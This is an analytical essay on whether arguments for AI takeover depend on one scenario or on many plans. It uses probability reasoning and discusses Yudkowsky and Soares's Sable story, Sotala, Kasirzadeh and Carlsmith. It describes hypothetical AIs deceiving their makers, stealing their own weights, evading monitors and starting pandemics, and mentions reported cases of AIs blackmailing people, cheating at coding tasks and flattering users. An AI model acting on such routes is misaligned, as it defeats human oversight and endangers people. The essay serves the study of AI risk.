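# Does the case for AI takeover depend on one plan or on many?

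## Takeover scenarios and the probability rules used to judge them

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse. Writers who think a takeover is likely usually describe a scenario in which an AI system acquires aims its developers did not intend, escapes their control and defeats humanity by some particular means. Critics argue that those means would fail. Defenders answer that the system would then have used others, so the two sides disagree about whether the critics have refuted anything.

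Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, suggested that an AI could kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines how far research on such machines has got, what stands in its way, and whether an AI could finish the work quickly. A commenter called the essay broadly a non sequitur because its evidence did little to settle the disagreement. The essayist replied that the aim was to assess one method, not to debunk AI risk as a whole.

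Both of them have a point. If the essayist is right about the machines, an AI has one fewer way to take over. How much that weakens the case for AI takeover depends on what else the AI could do, and on whether those alternatives would fail for the same reasons.

### Scenarios, routes and plans

A takeover "story" can mean a scenario, a route or a plan. A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of how a takeover might happen. In *AI 2027*, for example, a company uses each generation of AI to build and align the next, until a badly misaligned "Agent 4" deceives its makers and passes on something worse to its successor. A route is a general way to take over, such as cyberattack, persuasion or gradual economic control. A plan is a particular course of action along a route, and it can succeed or fail. On the cyberattack route, for example, an AI might plan to break into a specific cloud provider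 and run hidden copies of itself there.

An objection can apply to a scenario, a plan or a whole route to takeover without applying to the others. Finding the office politics in a scenario unbelievable gives a reader little reason to doubt the plan at its centre. Showing that diamond machines would take decades to develop would rule out one plan, or a small family of plans, but leave most of the weapons route open. The whole route would be in doubt if someone showed that an AI could not get any kind of weapon manufactured without humans noticing.

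Takeover also differs from extinction. An AI system with irreversible control might kill everyone, or it might keep people alive in comfort with no say in anything that matters. Extinction could happen without a takeover too, for example if a human group used AI to design a pathogen and released it. The term "existential risk" covers more than either. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in applying it to extinction and to any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The probabilities therefore differ. Someone who puts takeover at 20%, and extinction given takeover at 50%, puts extinction by that path at 10%. Even a good argument that no plan could reach every human on every island is about extinction, not takeover, because control might require far less.

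### When every step must work, and when one success is enough

A conjunctive argument is one in which several things must all happen. To get the probability that they all do, one multiplies, taking each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have occurred. The whole scenario then has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this about the story in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that each choice may seem plausible in isolation, but that after a few choices the particular path is very unlikely.

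The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, which can differ greatly from the overall chance of B. Suppose A is that an AI system gets unmonitored access to the internet, with a chance of 50%, and B is that it copies itself to outside servers, with a chance of 90% if it has access and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of B is then also 50%. Multiplying the two overall chances gives 25%, but the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, because B is much more likely once A has happened.

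A disjunctive argument is one in which any one of several things is enough. Here the quick method is to work out the chance that all of them fail. If each of n plans succeeds with probability p, each fails with probability 1 − p. If the plans are also independent, meaning that the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of another, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

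Two independent plans at 50% give 75%. Twenty independent plans at 5% each give 1 − 0.95²⁰, which is about 64%. (Adding the twenty chances together would give 100%, which is wrong because it counts the cases with several successes more than once.) The result is quite sensitive to both numbers:

| Chance that each plan succeeds | 1 plan | 5 plans | 20 plans | 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
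| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

This table explains much of the disagreement over takeover stories. A critic who gives a single plan a 5% chance and a defender who gives takeover a 64% chance may agree about every individual plan. They may also differ on p by a factor of fifty without noticing, since 0.1% and 5% both feel "very unlikely". With twenty plans, those values put the chance of takeover at 2% and 64%. Plans with no chance of success add nothing to the chance of takeover, however many there are.

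This calculation assumes that the twenty plans succeed or fail independently. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 5% again. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make later ones less likely to succeed. Neither assumption is obviously true of an AI system working against people who are watching it.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives limits that hold even without assuming independence. A disaster that needs several conditions can be no more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster that any of several conditions would cause is at least as probable as the most probable one. The entry adds that real cases mix the two structures, as when a disaster follows from A and B together or from C alone. Takeover has this mixed structure, because a plan succeeds only if all its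 steps do, but any one successful plan is enough. A plan of five independent steps at 55% each has about a 5% chance of success, and twenty independent plans like it again give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. So every detailed story of takeover can be improbable even if takeover is probable. But the claim that takeover is probable needs separate support, including some reason to think that nineteen other such plans exist.

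Defenders seldom give values for n or p, which leaves them open to an objection that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded an AI company, raise against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that the book's theory can be made to fit any observation after the fact but makes no firm predictions beforehand. They mainly target the claim that trained AIs will have alien motives and say little about the supply of plans, but the objection applies there too. If a defender may always add one more unnamed plan, no finding about any plan can lower the estimate. Defenders can fix this by saying roughly how many plans there are, how good each is and what they have in common, so that a finding about one plan can change the estimate.

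### Three claims that share the word "disjunctive"

Writers on AI risk use "disjunctive" for at least three different claims, which this section calls "many disasters", "many requirements" and "many plans". It is easy to mistake support for one claim for support for another.

The "many disasters" claim is that AI could make the world go badly wrong in several distinct ways. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) lists catastrophic misuse by humans, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine to cause the damage and no one can identify a single cause. Takeover as defined here belongs mainly under loss of control. Kaj Sotala gave an early and wide-ranging version of the claim in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*.

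"Many requirements" is the claim that humanity survives only if several things all go right. Soares argues this way. For example, he says researchers must solve alignment (the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend) in time, and the organisation that builds the system must be able to tell a real solution from a false one. The Effective Altruism Forum entry classes his model as disjunctive and contrasts it with that of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires six conditions to all be true. Both models call for multiplying probabilities, those of the steps to catastrophe in Carlsmith's and those of the steps to safety in Soares's. If three requirements for survival each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 51%, and the chance of failure, because at least one is not met, is 49%.

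The "many plans" claim is that a single AI system, or a group of copies working together, could try many courses of action and would need only one to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of their supplement. They write that Sable, the AI in their story, has many options and that the story follows one chosen arbitrarily. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of plans, applies to this claim.

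None of the three entails another. Barak shows how someone can accept many possible disasters while doubting that any AI has plans at all. In July 2026 he judged that current models fail in ways related to their assigned task, and that they mostly do not pretend to work on one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He does not rule out that such scheming will emerge, but four of the five families on his list would remain even if it never did.

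The number of plans an AI system has does not determine how many things humans must get right to stop it. If a system has a thousand plans that all begin with copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's data centre, humans only have to keep the weights in. Conversely, a system might have a single workable plan, but the only defence might require three things: the developer records the system's activity, somebody reads the record, and somebody with authority then switches the system off.

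There can be many plans or many requirements without many kinds of disaster. A thousand plans for the same takeover lead to one kind of disaster, and Soares's requirements are all safeguards against misaligned AI, since he leaves out misuse. Many kinds of disaster do not imply many requirements either, because a single measure, such as a halt to building the most capable systems, might in principle prevent them all.

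The distinction helps in reading the defenders. In *Why did you pick this setup?* Yudkowsky and Soares describe other ways a story like theirs could start. A breakthrough in memory or lifelong learning might produce a more general kind of AI. Progress might instead stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm, or it might continue slowly without a breakthrough while AI spreads through the economy, until one day the systems could push humans aside if they coordinated. These different routes to a dangerous AI make it more credible that one will exist at some point, but they have no bearing on how many plans it would have for taking over. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, uses "disjunctive" in yet another sense, for the hypothesis that an AI able to do science would quickly outperform humans because any one of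 several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If true, this claim about ability might raise p for a great many plans, but one would still have to show that the plans exist and that ability is what they lack.

### Sudden takeover and accumulated loss

In the scenarios so far, an AI system acts and either wins or fails. Kasirzadeh calls the usual version of this view the decisive hypothesis, which holds that existential risk from superintelligent AI is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her standard example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which gathers resources and resists shutdown because both serve that goal. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller, survivable disruptions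 that together weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

In her comparison, the decisive path starts from a single superintelligent system that reaches into every part of society, and it accelerates in one direction from the outset. The accumulative path starts from many AI systems that each do local damage. These disruptions spread through particular clusters of institutions and then begin to interact. Partial recoveries are possible along the way, but each recovery starts from a weaker position.

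In her example, set in 2040, manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights have been getting worse for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot instead of cooperating. Governments busy with crises at home fail to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

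Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without the species dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, and the hypothesis requires a collapse without recovery. She acknowledges that nobody yet has good methods for finding the thresholds or quantifying the risk, and she leaves simulation of the process to future work.

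An accumulation scenario has many causes, but its structure is closer to conjunctive than disjunctive. In the 2040 scenario, the catastrophe requires several disruptions together, plus a trigger. Each disruption makes the next more likely, which keeps their joint probability from becoming tiny. Suppose three disruptions would each have a 30% chance on their own. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3%. If the first raises the chance of the second to 60%, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 90%, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16%.

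The argument from many plans therefore applies mostly to the decisive kind of risk. It applies only if there is an agent that has aims, can choose among courses of action and can switch when one fails. The 2040 scenario has no such agent and ends with no AI in control of anything, so it is an existential catastrophe without a takeover. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most probably be a hot mess, and for the same reason his worry depends little on whether a particular plan would fail or how many plans there are.

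A slow build-up differs from an accumulation, however. In *AI 2027*, the AIs gain their position over several generations of models, inside a company and a government that come to rely on them. Barak finds this more realistic than the story of Sable because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability. The scenario still includes an AI that deliberately deceives its makers. Gradual economic control can work the same way. The systems may gain influence lawfully and bit by bit over many years, and only then be able to choose among plans for making it permanent.

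## Whether the argument rests on one story

Yudkowsky and Soares give three chapters of their book to Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic has just finished training. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) outlines the plot. Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It carries out cyberattacks, which intelligence agencies blame on human hackers, and it gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. In her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper writes that the AI explores many ways of gaining power before it releases the virus, which spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers that people will want an AI to cure. Sable later improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves,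 covers the Earth with power plants and launches space probes, and humanity dies out.

### What the authors say the story is for

Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story "isn't a prediction" in *One Extinction Scenario*, the page of their online supplement that introduces it. They think a story can persuade people in ways that dry reasoning can't, but they warn readers against fixing on one narrative. They set the story in the near future because that made it easier to write, not because they are confident that events will move so soon. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would confuse a reader, as an account of life today would have confused someone in 1925. They therefore call their story more plausible than the truth will be, and so less realistic.

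The story's slower pace is also deliberate. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. The slower version is partly meant to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more committed to some parts of the story than to others. Their best guess is that one AI will cross an important threshold of ability before the rest, as humans did among the primates, although they say in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* that their argument doesn't require this. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the ending as their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. A critic who attacks the lone AI or the microscopic factories is therefore disputing something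 they believe, even if their main argument doesn't need it.

That argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict in detail how a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent AI would go.
2. An outcome can be predictable even when the path to it isn't, provided that almost every path ends there.
3. Almost every path from a misaligned superintelligence ends in disaster, because an AI with many options can switch when one of them fails.

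If all three are true, the disaster is predictable even though each specific story about it is improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome an "easy call" and the details "hard calls".

The first premise is hard to dispute, and everyday physics has examples of the second. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* reports that the book uses the example of an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. The third premise is the contested one, and the story does little to establish it.

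To see why, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, each with a 0.1% chance. These are complete futures, so only one can happen and their probabilities add up. (The previous section's formula for independent plans is for cases where several plans might succeed.) If 900 of the futures end in takeover, the chance of takeover is 90%, even though each takeover story has only a 0.1% chance. If 100 do, the chance is 10%, even though there are still a hundred different ways for takeover to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories might have convinced readers better than one. They may be right about the readers, but a hundred stories would show only that many paths lead to ruin, and the argument depends on almost all paths leading there.

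The authors respond by inviting unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is at least a claim about the share of futures that end badly. But the first part of the book tries to settle whether a tame or weak AI is unrealistic, and the authors say their case ultimately rests on the arguments there. The Sable story is therefore unnecessary for readers who accept those arguments and gives other readers no reason to change their minds.

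### What the chess comparison can support

Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise by comparing humanity to a person playing against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), we can be sure that Stockfish will win without knowing which moves it will play. The introductory site AISafety.info says the same of the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, and points out that anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does. It adds that the argument matters only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly effective ones. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a careful child can draw against any opponent. AISafety.info argues that the real world is easily complex enough, since an AI could combine persuasion, hacking and new technology and carry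 out many strategies at once.

Chess does show that the second premise can be true. Two players will almost certainly never repeat a particular long game, yet nearly every game between Stockfish and an amateur ends the same way. But we know this about chess because people have measured it. Players have Elo ratings, which statisticians calculate from the results of past games, and a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

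1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. With a gap of 818 points, the best human in history could expect roughly one point in 110 games, most likely from two draws.

An AI trying to take over the world has no such rating. It has played no earlier games against humanity, nobody has written down the rules, and either side might change them partway through. The comparison shows that one can sometimes predict the winner without predicting the moves, but it gives no independent reason to think that humanity is in the amateur's position, and it doesn't show how large the gap would be. This matters especially for the Sable story, which, according to AI Frontiers, is meant to suggest that even an AI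 akin to a "moderately genius human" would win. Such an AI wouldn't out-think the best humans as Stockfish does, so its advantage would have to come from working quickly, never resting and making many copies of itself that all pursue the same goal.

Chess players also normally start with equal pieces, unlike humanity and a newly escaped AI in a conflict. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous essayist titotal tested how much this matters by playing against full-strength Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and that version of Stockfish's at 3549, which gives them about one chance in 1.3 million in an equal game.

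| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's material advantage | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 50% |
| Rook | 14% | 2% |

Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to titotal when it played without its queen. titotal avoided complications and traded pieces whenever possible, because the extra queen mattered more with fewer pieces on the board. Against a Stockfish missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get a win. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every game. These are small samples from one player, but the difference between the queen and rook results is too large to be luck.

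The extra queen was not a response to any particular plan, which I find the most interesting part of the experiment for the dispute over plans.

 titotal didn't have to foresee what Stockfish would try, because the missing queen made nearly everything it could try less likely to work. The essay on Stockfish's limits contains an even clearer case, a position that chess players call a fortress. White has extra pieces and can move its rooks wherever it likes, but Black can shuffle its king back and forth for ever and White can't make progress. Stockfish wrongly evaluates the position as winning for White. White has plenty of legal moves there, and none of them wins.

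The same essay uses Stockfish's mistake to support the other side. An engine can misjudge positions that a beginner understands and still beat every human, so finding an isolated weakness in an AI doesn't show that humans would win.

titotal acknowledges that the real world differs from chess in ways that help the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against each other. But an AI that humans caught early could face all the world's militaries while still relying on people for its electricity and servers. A commenter objected that spotting deception is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would stay hidden until it had already won. The point is a serious one, since titotal knew from the first move that a game was under way. The advantage also has to be in capable hands. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry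 Kaufman, who observes that a handicap is worth less to a weaker player, and recalls losing many childhood games to their father with an extra queen.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* disagreed about whether the world's complexity favors the more intelligent side. One thought that real life is so far beyond human understanding that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably decide the contest. Another replied that under great uncertainty, intelligence helps only on average and over a long time, so it might not decide a single struggle, just as a very clever person can't forecast next year's weather much better than anyone else. Physical limits may also narrow a superintelligence's options. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that scientists understand the physics of energy so well that any technology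 a superintelligence built to produce energy would probably be one humans had at least considered.

### Sotala's earlier reply

The chess comparison assumes that an AI would have many good moves. Years before the book, Sotala tried to list them in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of posts that he began in 2016. He was answering critics who said that the case for AI risk requires a whole sequence of events: the AI must escape, become powerful enough to take over, and do so before anyone notices. He replied that each stage can happen in several ways, so blocking one way is not enough.

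His first post covers the stage at which AIs gain a decisive advantage and gives four ways it could happen. In a "hardware overhang", computers become powerful enough to run thousands or millions of AIs before anyone knows how to write one, so the first working program can spread at once. In a "speed explosion", AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner. In an "intelligence explosion", AIs design cleverer AIs. In the fourth, slower way, businesses and governments hand over tasks to save money until AIs run large parts of society. Sotala notes that these can combine. For example, an AI that has gradually gained great power could then find a way to make itself far more capable.

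Sotala widened the list in his 2018 chapter. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he concedes that critics are right that the usual story is very specific and has many burdensome details. He then varies the details one at a time. The AI's advantage might be decisive (enough for complete world domination) or only "major" (enough to cause ten million or more deaths). The AI does not have to be superintelligent, because a "crucial capability" such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough. It also does not have to escape, because its makers might release it to make money, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust it. It might even be in control while still confined, if it gave a company advice that had never been wrong and no employee dared to ignore it.

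In one of his example scenarios, Google follows the recommendations of a strategic advisor AI and grows too powerful for society to stop, while code that the AI wrote quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. In another, many weak AIs each suspect that a stronger rival is coming. They attack humanity despite poor odds because they expect them to worsen with time, and they do catastrophic damage before humans contain them.

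If subtypes are counted separately, Sotala's summary table lists nine sources of capability, nine ways for an AI to become autonomous, two levels of advantage, and either one AI or several. That makes 324 combinations. If developers blocked both of the escape routes he lists, 252 would remain. An objection to Sable's theft of its own weights therefore leaves most of the combinations open.

However, the 324 combinations shouldn't be counted as 324 plans, let alone 324 independent chances of success. Some hardly make sense, and half involve only a major advantage, which could mean a terrible disaster that humans survive and recover from. The table also contains no probabilities. Sotala rebuts the single-story objection by showing that the classic story's details are replaceable, but he doesn't show that any of the replacements would work.

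### Objections to Sable that reach other plans

Critics of the book usually object to more than the details of its plot. Kraus argues that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also an opportunity to stop an AI like it. Such an AI might struggle to hide its aims if researchers took warning signs more seriously, such as when it starts thinking in a language they can't interpret. Better security at AI companies might stop it from stealing its weights, and better security at biological laboratories might stop the pandemic. He also suggests having cheap, fast language models check an AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. He doubts that even a superintelligence could quickly invent something like self-replicating factories, and he points out that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, some of which might oppose it.

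These objections differ greatly in how many plans they would affect:

| If this were true | it would stop | but leave |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic factories take decades to invent | Plans that need them soon | Pandemics, cyberattacks, persuasion, economic control |
| Laboratories have tight security | Plans that need an outside laboratory to make a pathogen | Plans that use no pathogen |
| AI companies keep their weights secure | Plans that begin with a stolen copy | AIs that people release or obey |
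| Other models reliably read everything an AI writes and stores | Plans that the AI must prepare under monitoring | Plans it can prepare elsewhere, or with the monitors' help |
| Rival AIs reliably defend humans | Potentially all plans | Plans the rivals can't stop |
| Trained AIs don't acquire aims that conflict with ours | All plans by misaligned AIs | Human misuse and other disasters |

Yudkowsky and Soares contest the broader objections more than the narrow ones, which makes sense if they think the plot is replaceable. The dispute over rival AIs is not about Sable's plan. Kraus reports their reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep any of these systems on their side, so the AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. He answers that alignment may be easier than they think and might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

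Kraus also objects to the story's setting. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He finds this unrealistic today and even less believable in a future with such capable systems. Replacing the virus with another weapon would not fix this, because that weapon would also have to work in a world where people were paying attention.

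In *More Was Possible*, a review from September 2025, Collier argues that the book's conclusion depends on details its authors treat as optional. She writes that "Details matter" because slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. She says the authors assume that AI will progress rapidly from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that the danger will come from one AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. The first assumption, which she calls fast takeoff, gets two sentences in the book's introduction. If progress is more gradual, people can study weaker systems and correct their mistakes, which undermines the authors' claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and she disagrees.

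The supplement partly supports him, since one of its alternative openings starts gradually, without any breakthrough, and still leads to takeover. But Collier mostly objects to the certainty of the claim, and on that point her argument is stronger. In a gradual future, the AIs have to get through years in which humans might notice problems and fix them. Takeover could still follow, but the claim that almost every path leads there needs an argument that the fixes would fail, which an alternative opening does not provide.

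She also says that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky expected people to design AIs by hand, and concluded that the AIs would have alien values. The book now starts from the opposite premise, that developers grow AIs through training without understanding them, and gives this as a reason to expect alien values also.

Barnett and colleagues similarly complain that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AIs blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler, and say that their theory of alien drives predicts this. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are recognisably human. When AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence, because companies trained the AIs to do so. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies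 to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but there is no reason to believe in it without specific evidence. They add that, as of November 2025, people had rarely if ever caught AIs plotting to kill everyone, despite millions of conversations a day.

It is fair to expect a theory of AI motives to make predictions about existing systems, and Barnett and colleagues are right that no behaviour could count against a theory if its defenders treat bad behaviour as support and discount good behaviour. Their cookie example is less convincing, because we understand a colleague's motives from long experience of other people, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs far more capable than any human. More importantly, a forecast can be tested even if it doesn't specify the winning plan. "Stockfish will beat this amateur" doesn't specify any moves, and titotal's games showed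 exactly how large a handicap makes it false. A forecast about takeover becomes unfalsifiable only if its defenders also refuse to say what would count as a large enough handicap.

Piper's review shows that someone can doubt the book's conclusion and still accept that an AI would have many routes to takeover. She thinks the book's strongest claim is that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and she prefers to support it with her experience as a parent. Young children who try to trick their parents don't know which clues give them away, such as superglue all over their hands. She thinks a superintelligence would see human plans to contain it in much the same way. She also doubts that people would follow even a perfect containment system designed by security experts, because they already run AI output on their own computers without checking it.

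Her doubts are about other premises. She thinks companies might build AIs that answer questions brilliantly without having long-term goals, and that the book barely argues against this. She is also unsure whether developers can shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people safe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book review*, Scott Alexander likewise treats Sable as just an example. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and estimates that MIRI puts it at around 95% to 99%. Since he doesn't hold Sable's particular plan against the book, the gap must come mostly from something else.

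But Piper concedes only that humans would lose to an entity that surpasses all of them by as much as she surpasses her five-year-old. Sable is not that capable when it first escapes, and becomes a true superintelligence only after the pandemic. Someone could agree with her about the end of the story and still expect humans to stop the AI near the beginning, when it has fewer resources and its plans depend more on people.

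### When a failed plan counts against the others

An objection to one plan refutes the conclusion only if it applies to every plan. To test an objection, one can replace the part of the story it attacks and see whether it still applies. Suppose a critic shows that Sable couldn't have made its virus. If one replaces the virus with control of the power grid, the objection no longer applies. If the critic shows instead that Sable couldn't have done months of secret work without someone noticing, the power-grid plan may well fail too, since it would probably also take months of secret work. The critic would then have to consider plans that are quick, or that an AI could pursue openly as part of its job.

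An objection that fails this test can still lower the estimate. A reader might be evenly split between thinking takeover plans are mostly sound and thinking they are mostly fantasy. Suppose a detailed plan has a 60% chance of surviving expert scrutiny if the first view is right, and only a 10% chance if the second is. When one plan fails, the reader should lower the probability of the first view from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. If three plans in a row fail, it falls to about 8%. Defenders who dismiss each refutation because there are always other plans are ignoring this evidence.

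The calculation assumes that the failed plans are a fair sample of the plans an AI might have. The sample could be biased in either direction. Yudkowsky and Soares picked a setup they found plausible, so its failure might suggest that less plausible alternatives would fail too. But they also picked it because it was easy to write, and people can examine only the plans that people have thought of. An amateur who can't find a winning move learns little about whether Stockfish could find one. A critic can avoid this problem by arguing from something, such as time, secrecy or human help, that any plan would need, including one nobody has thought of.

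## How long chains and long lists distort estimates

Most of the examples so far have used invented probabilities, but Carlsmith (2021) gives his own estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimates how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

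### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith split the catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
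| 3. Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise is almost the same thing as takeover, so these figures put takeover at 5.4% and the catastrophe at about 5%.

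Although the chain is conjunctive, it allows for many plans. Carlsmith describes AI systems that might hack computers, earn or steal money, hire people, gain political influence or threaten humans with weapons. Each of these is a way for the fifth premise to come true, so his 40% already covers all the plans together. The argument from many plans can therefore raise his estimate only so far. If an AI had so many good plans that the fifth premise were certain, the final figure would rise from 5% to about 13%. If the fourth were certain too, it would reach about 20%. To justify a higher figure, someone would have to argue about whether people will build these systems and how hard they are to align.

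Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also calls the product a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he had changed only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78% to reach 10%.

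### What survival would require

Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* responds to a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises: people can build the systems, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, and the misaligned ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%.

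Much of this gap comes from disagreement about the world. Soares thinks an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so people are unlikely to get a survivable disaster to learn from. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith had some sympathy with the first point and was considering raising his estimate for his fifth premise because of it. He disagreed with the second point, and could imagine research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI killed 50 million people before humans regained control.

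But Soares also objected to the form of the argument. Carlsmith had tried to guard against bias by restating it positively: humanity avoids this catastrophe if nobody can build the systems, or if alignment isn't much harder, or if misaligned systems fail to disempower people. Soares pointed out that this gives catastrophe a list of things that must all happen, while survival needs only one. He wanted to see the opposite arrangement as well. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent. A reader trying to be reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which puts survival at 22.5%. (Soares says these are not his own numbers.)

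Someone who found both calculations convincing would assign 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, leaving 72.5% unaccounted for. Estimating both probabilities is a useful check because it reveals an inconsistency that either calculation alone would hide, though it doesn't show which one to change. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three of Soares's conditions. For instance, humanity might survive with less than 20 years' notice, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

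In 2022 Soares set out the argument at greater length. He thinks survival is a small target to hit, and he wrote partly because people kept telling him that catastrophe sounded like one. He thinks humanity must solve alignment in time, recognise a real solution, and have enough coordination across the wider world, including governments and competing developers, for the developers to use that solution. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

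He called this a toy model and admitted that the conditions can substitute for each other. A very good technical solution might make global coordination less necessary. Humanity might also avoid the problem altogether, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers before it builds AI of this kind.

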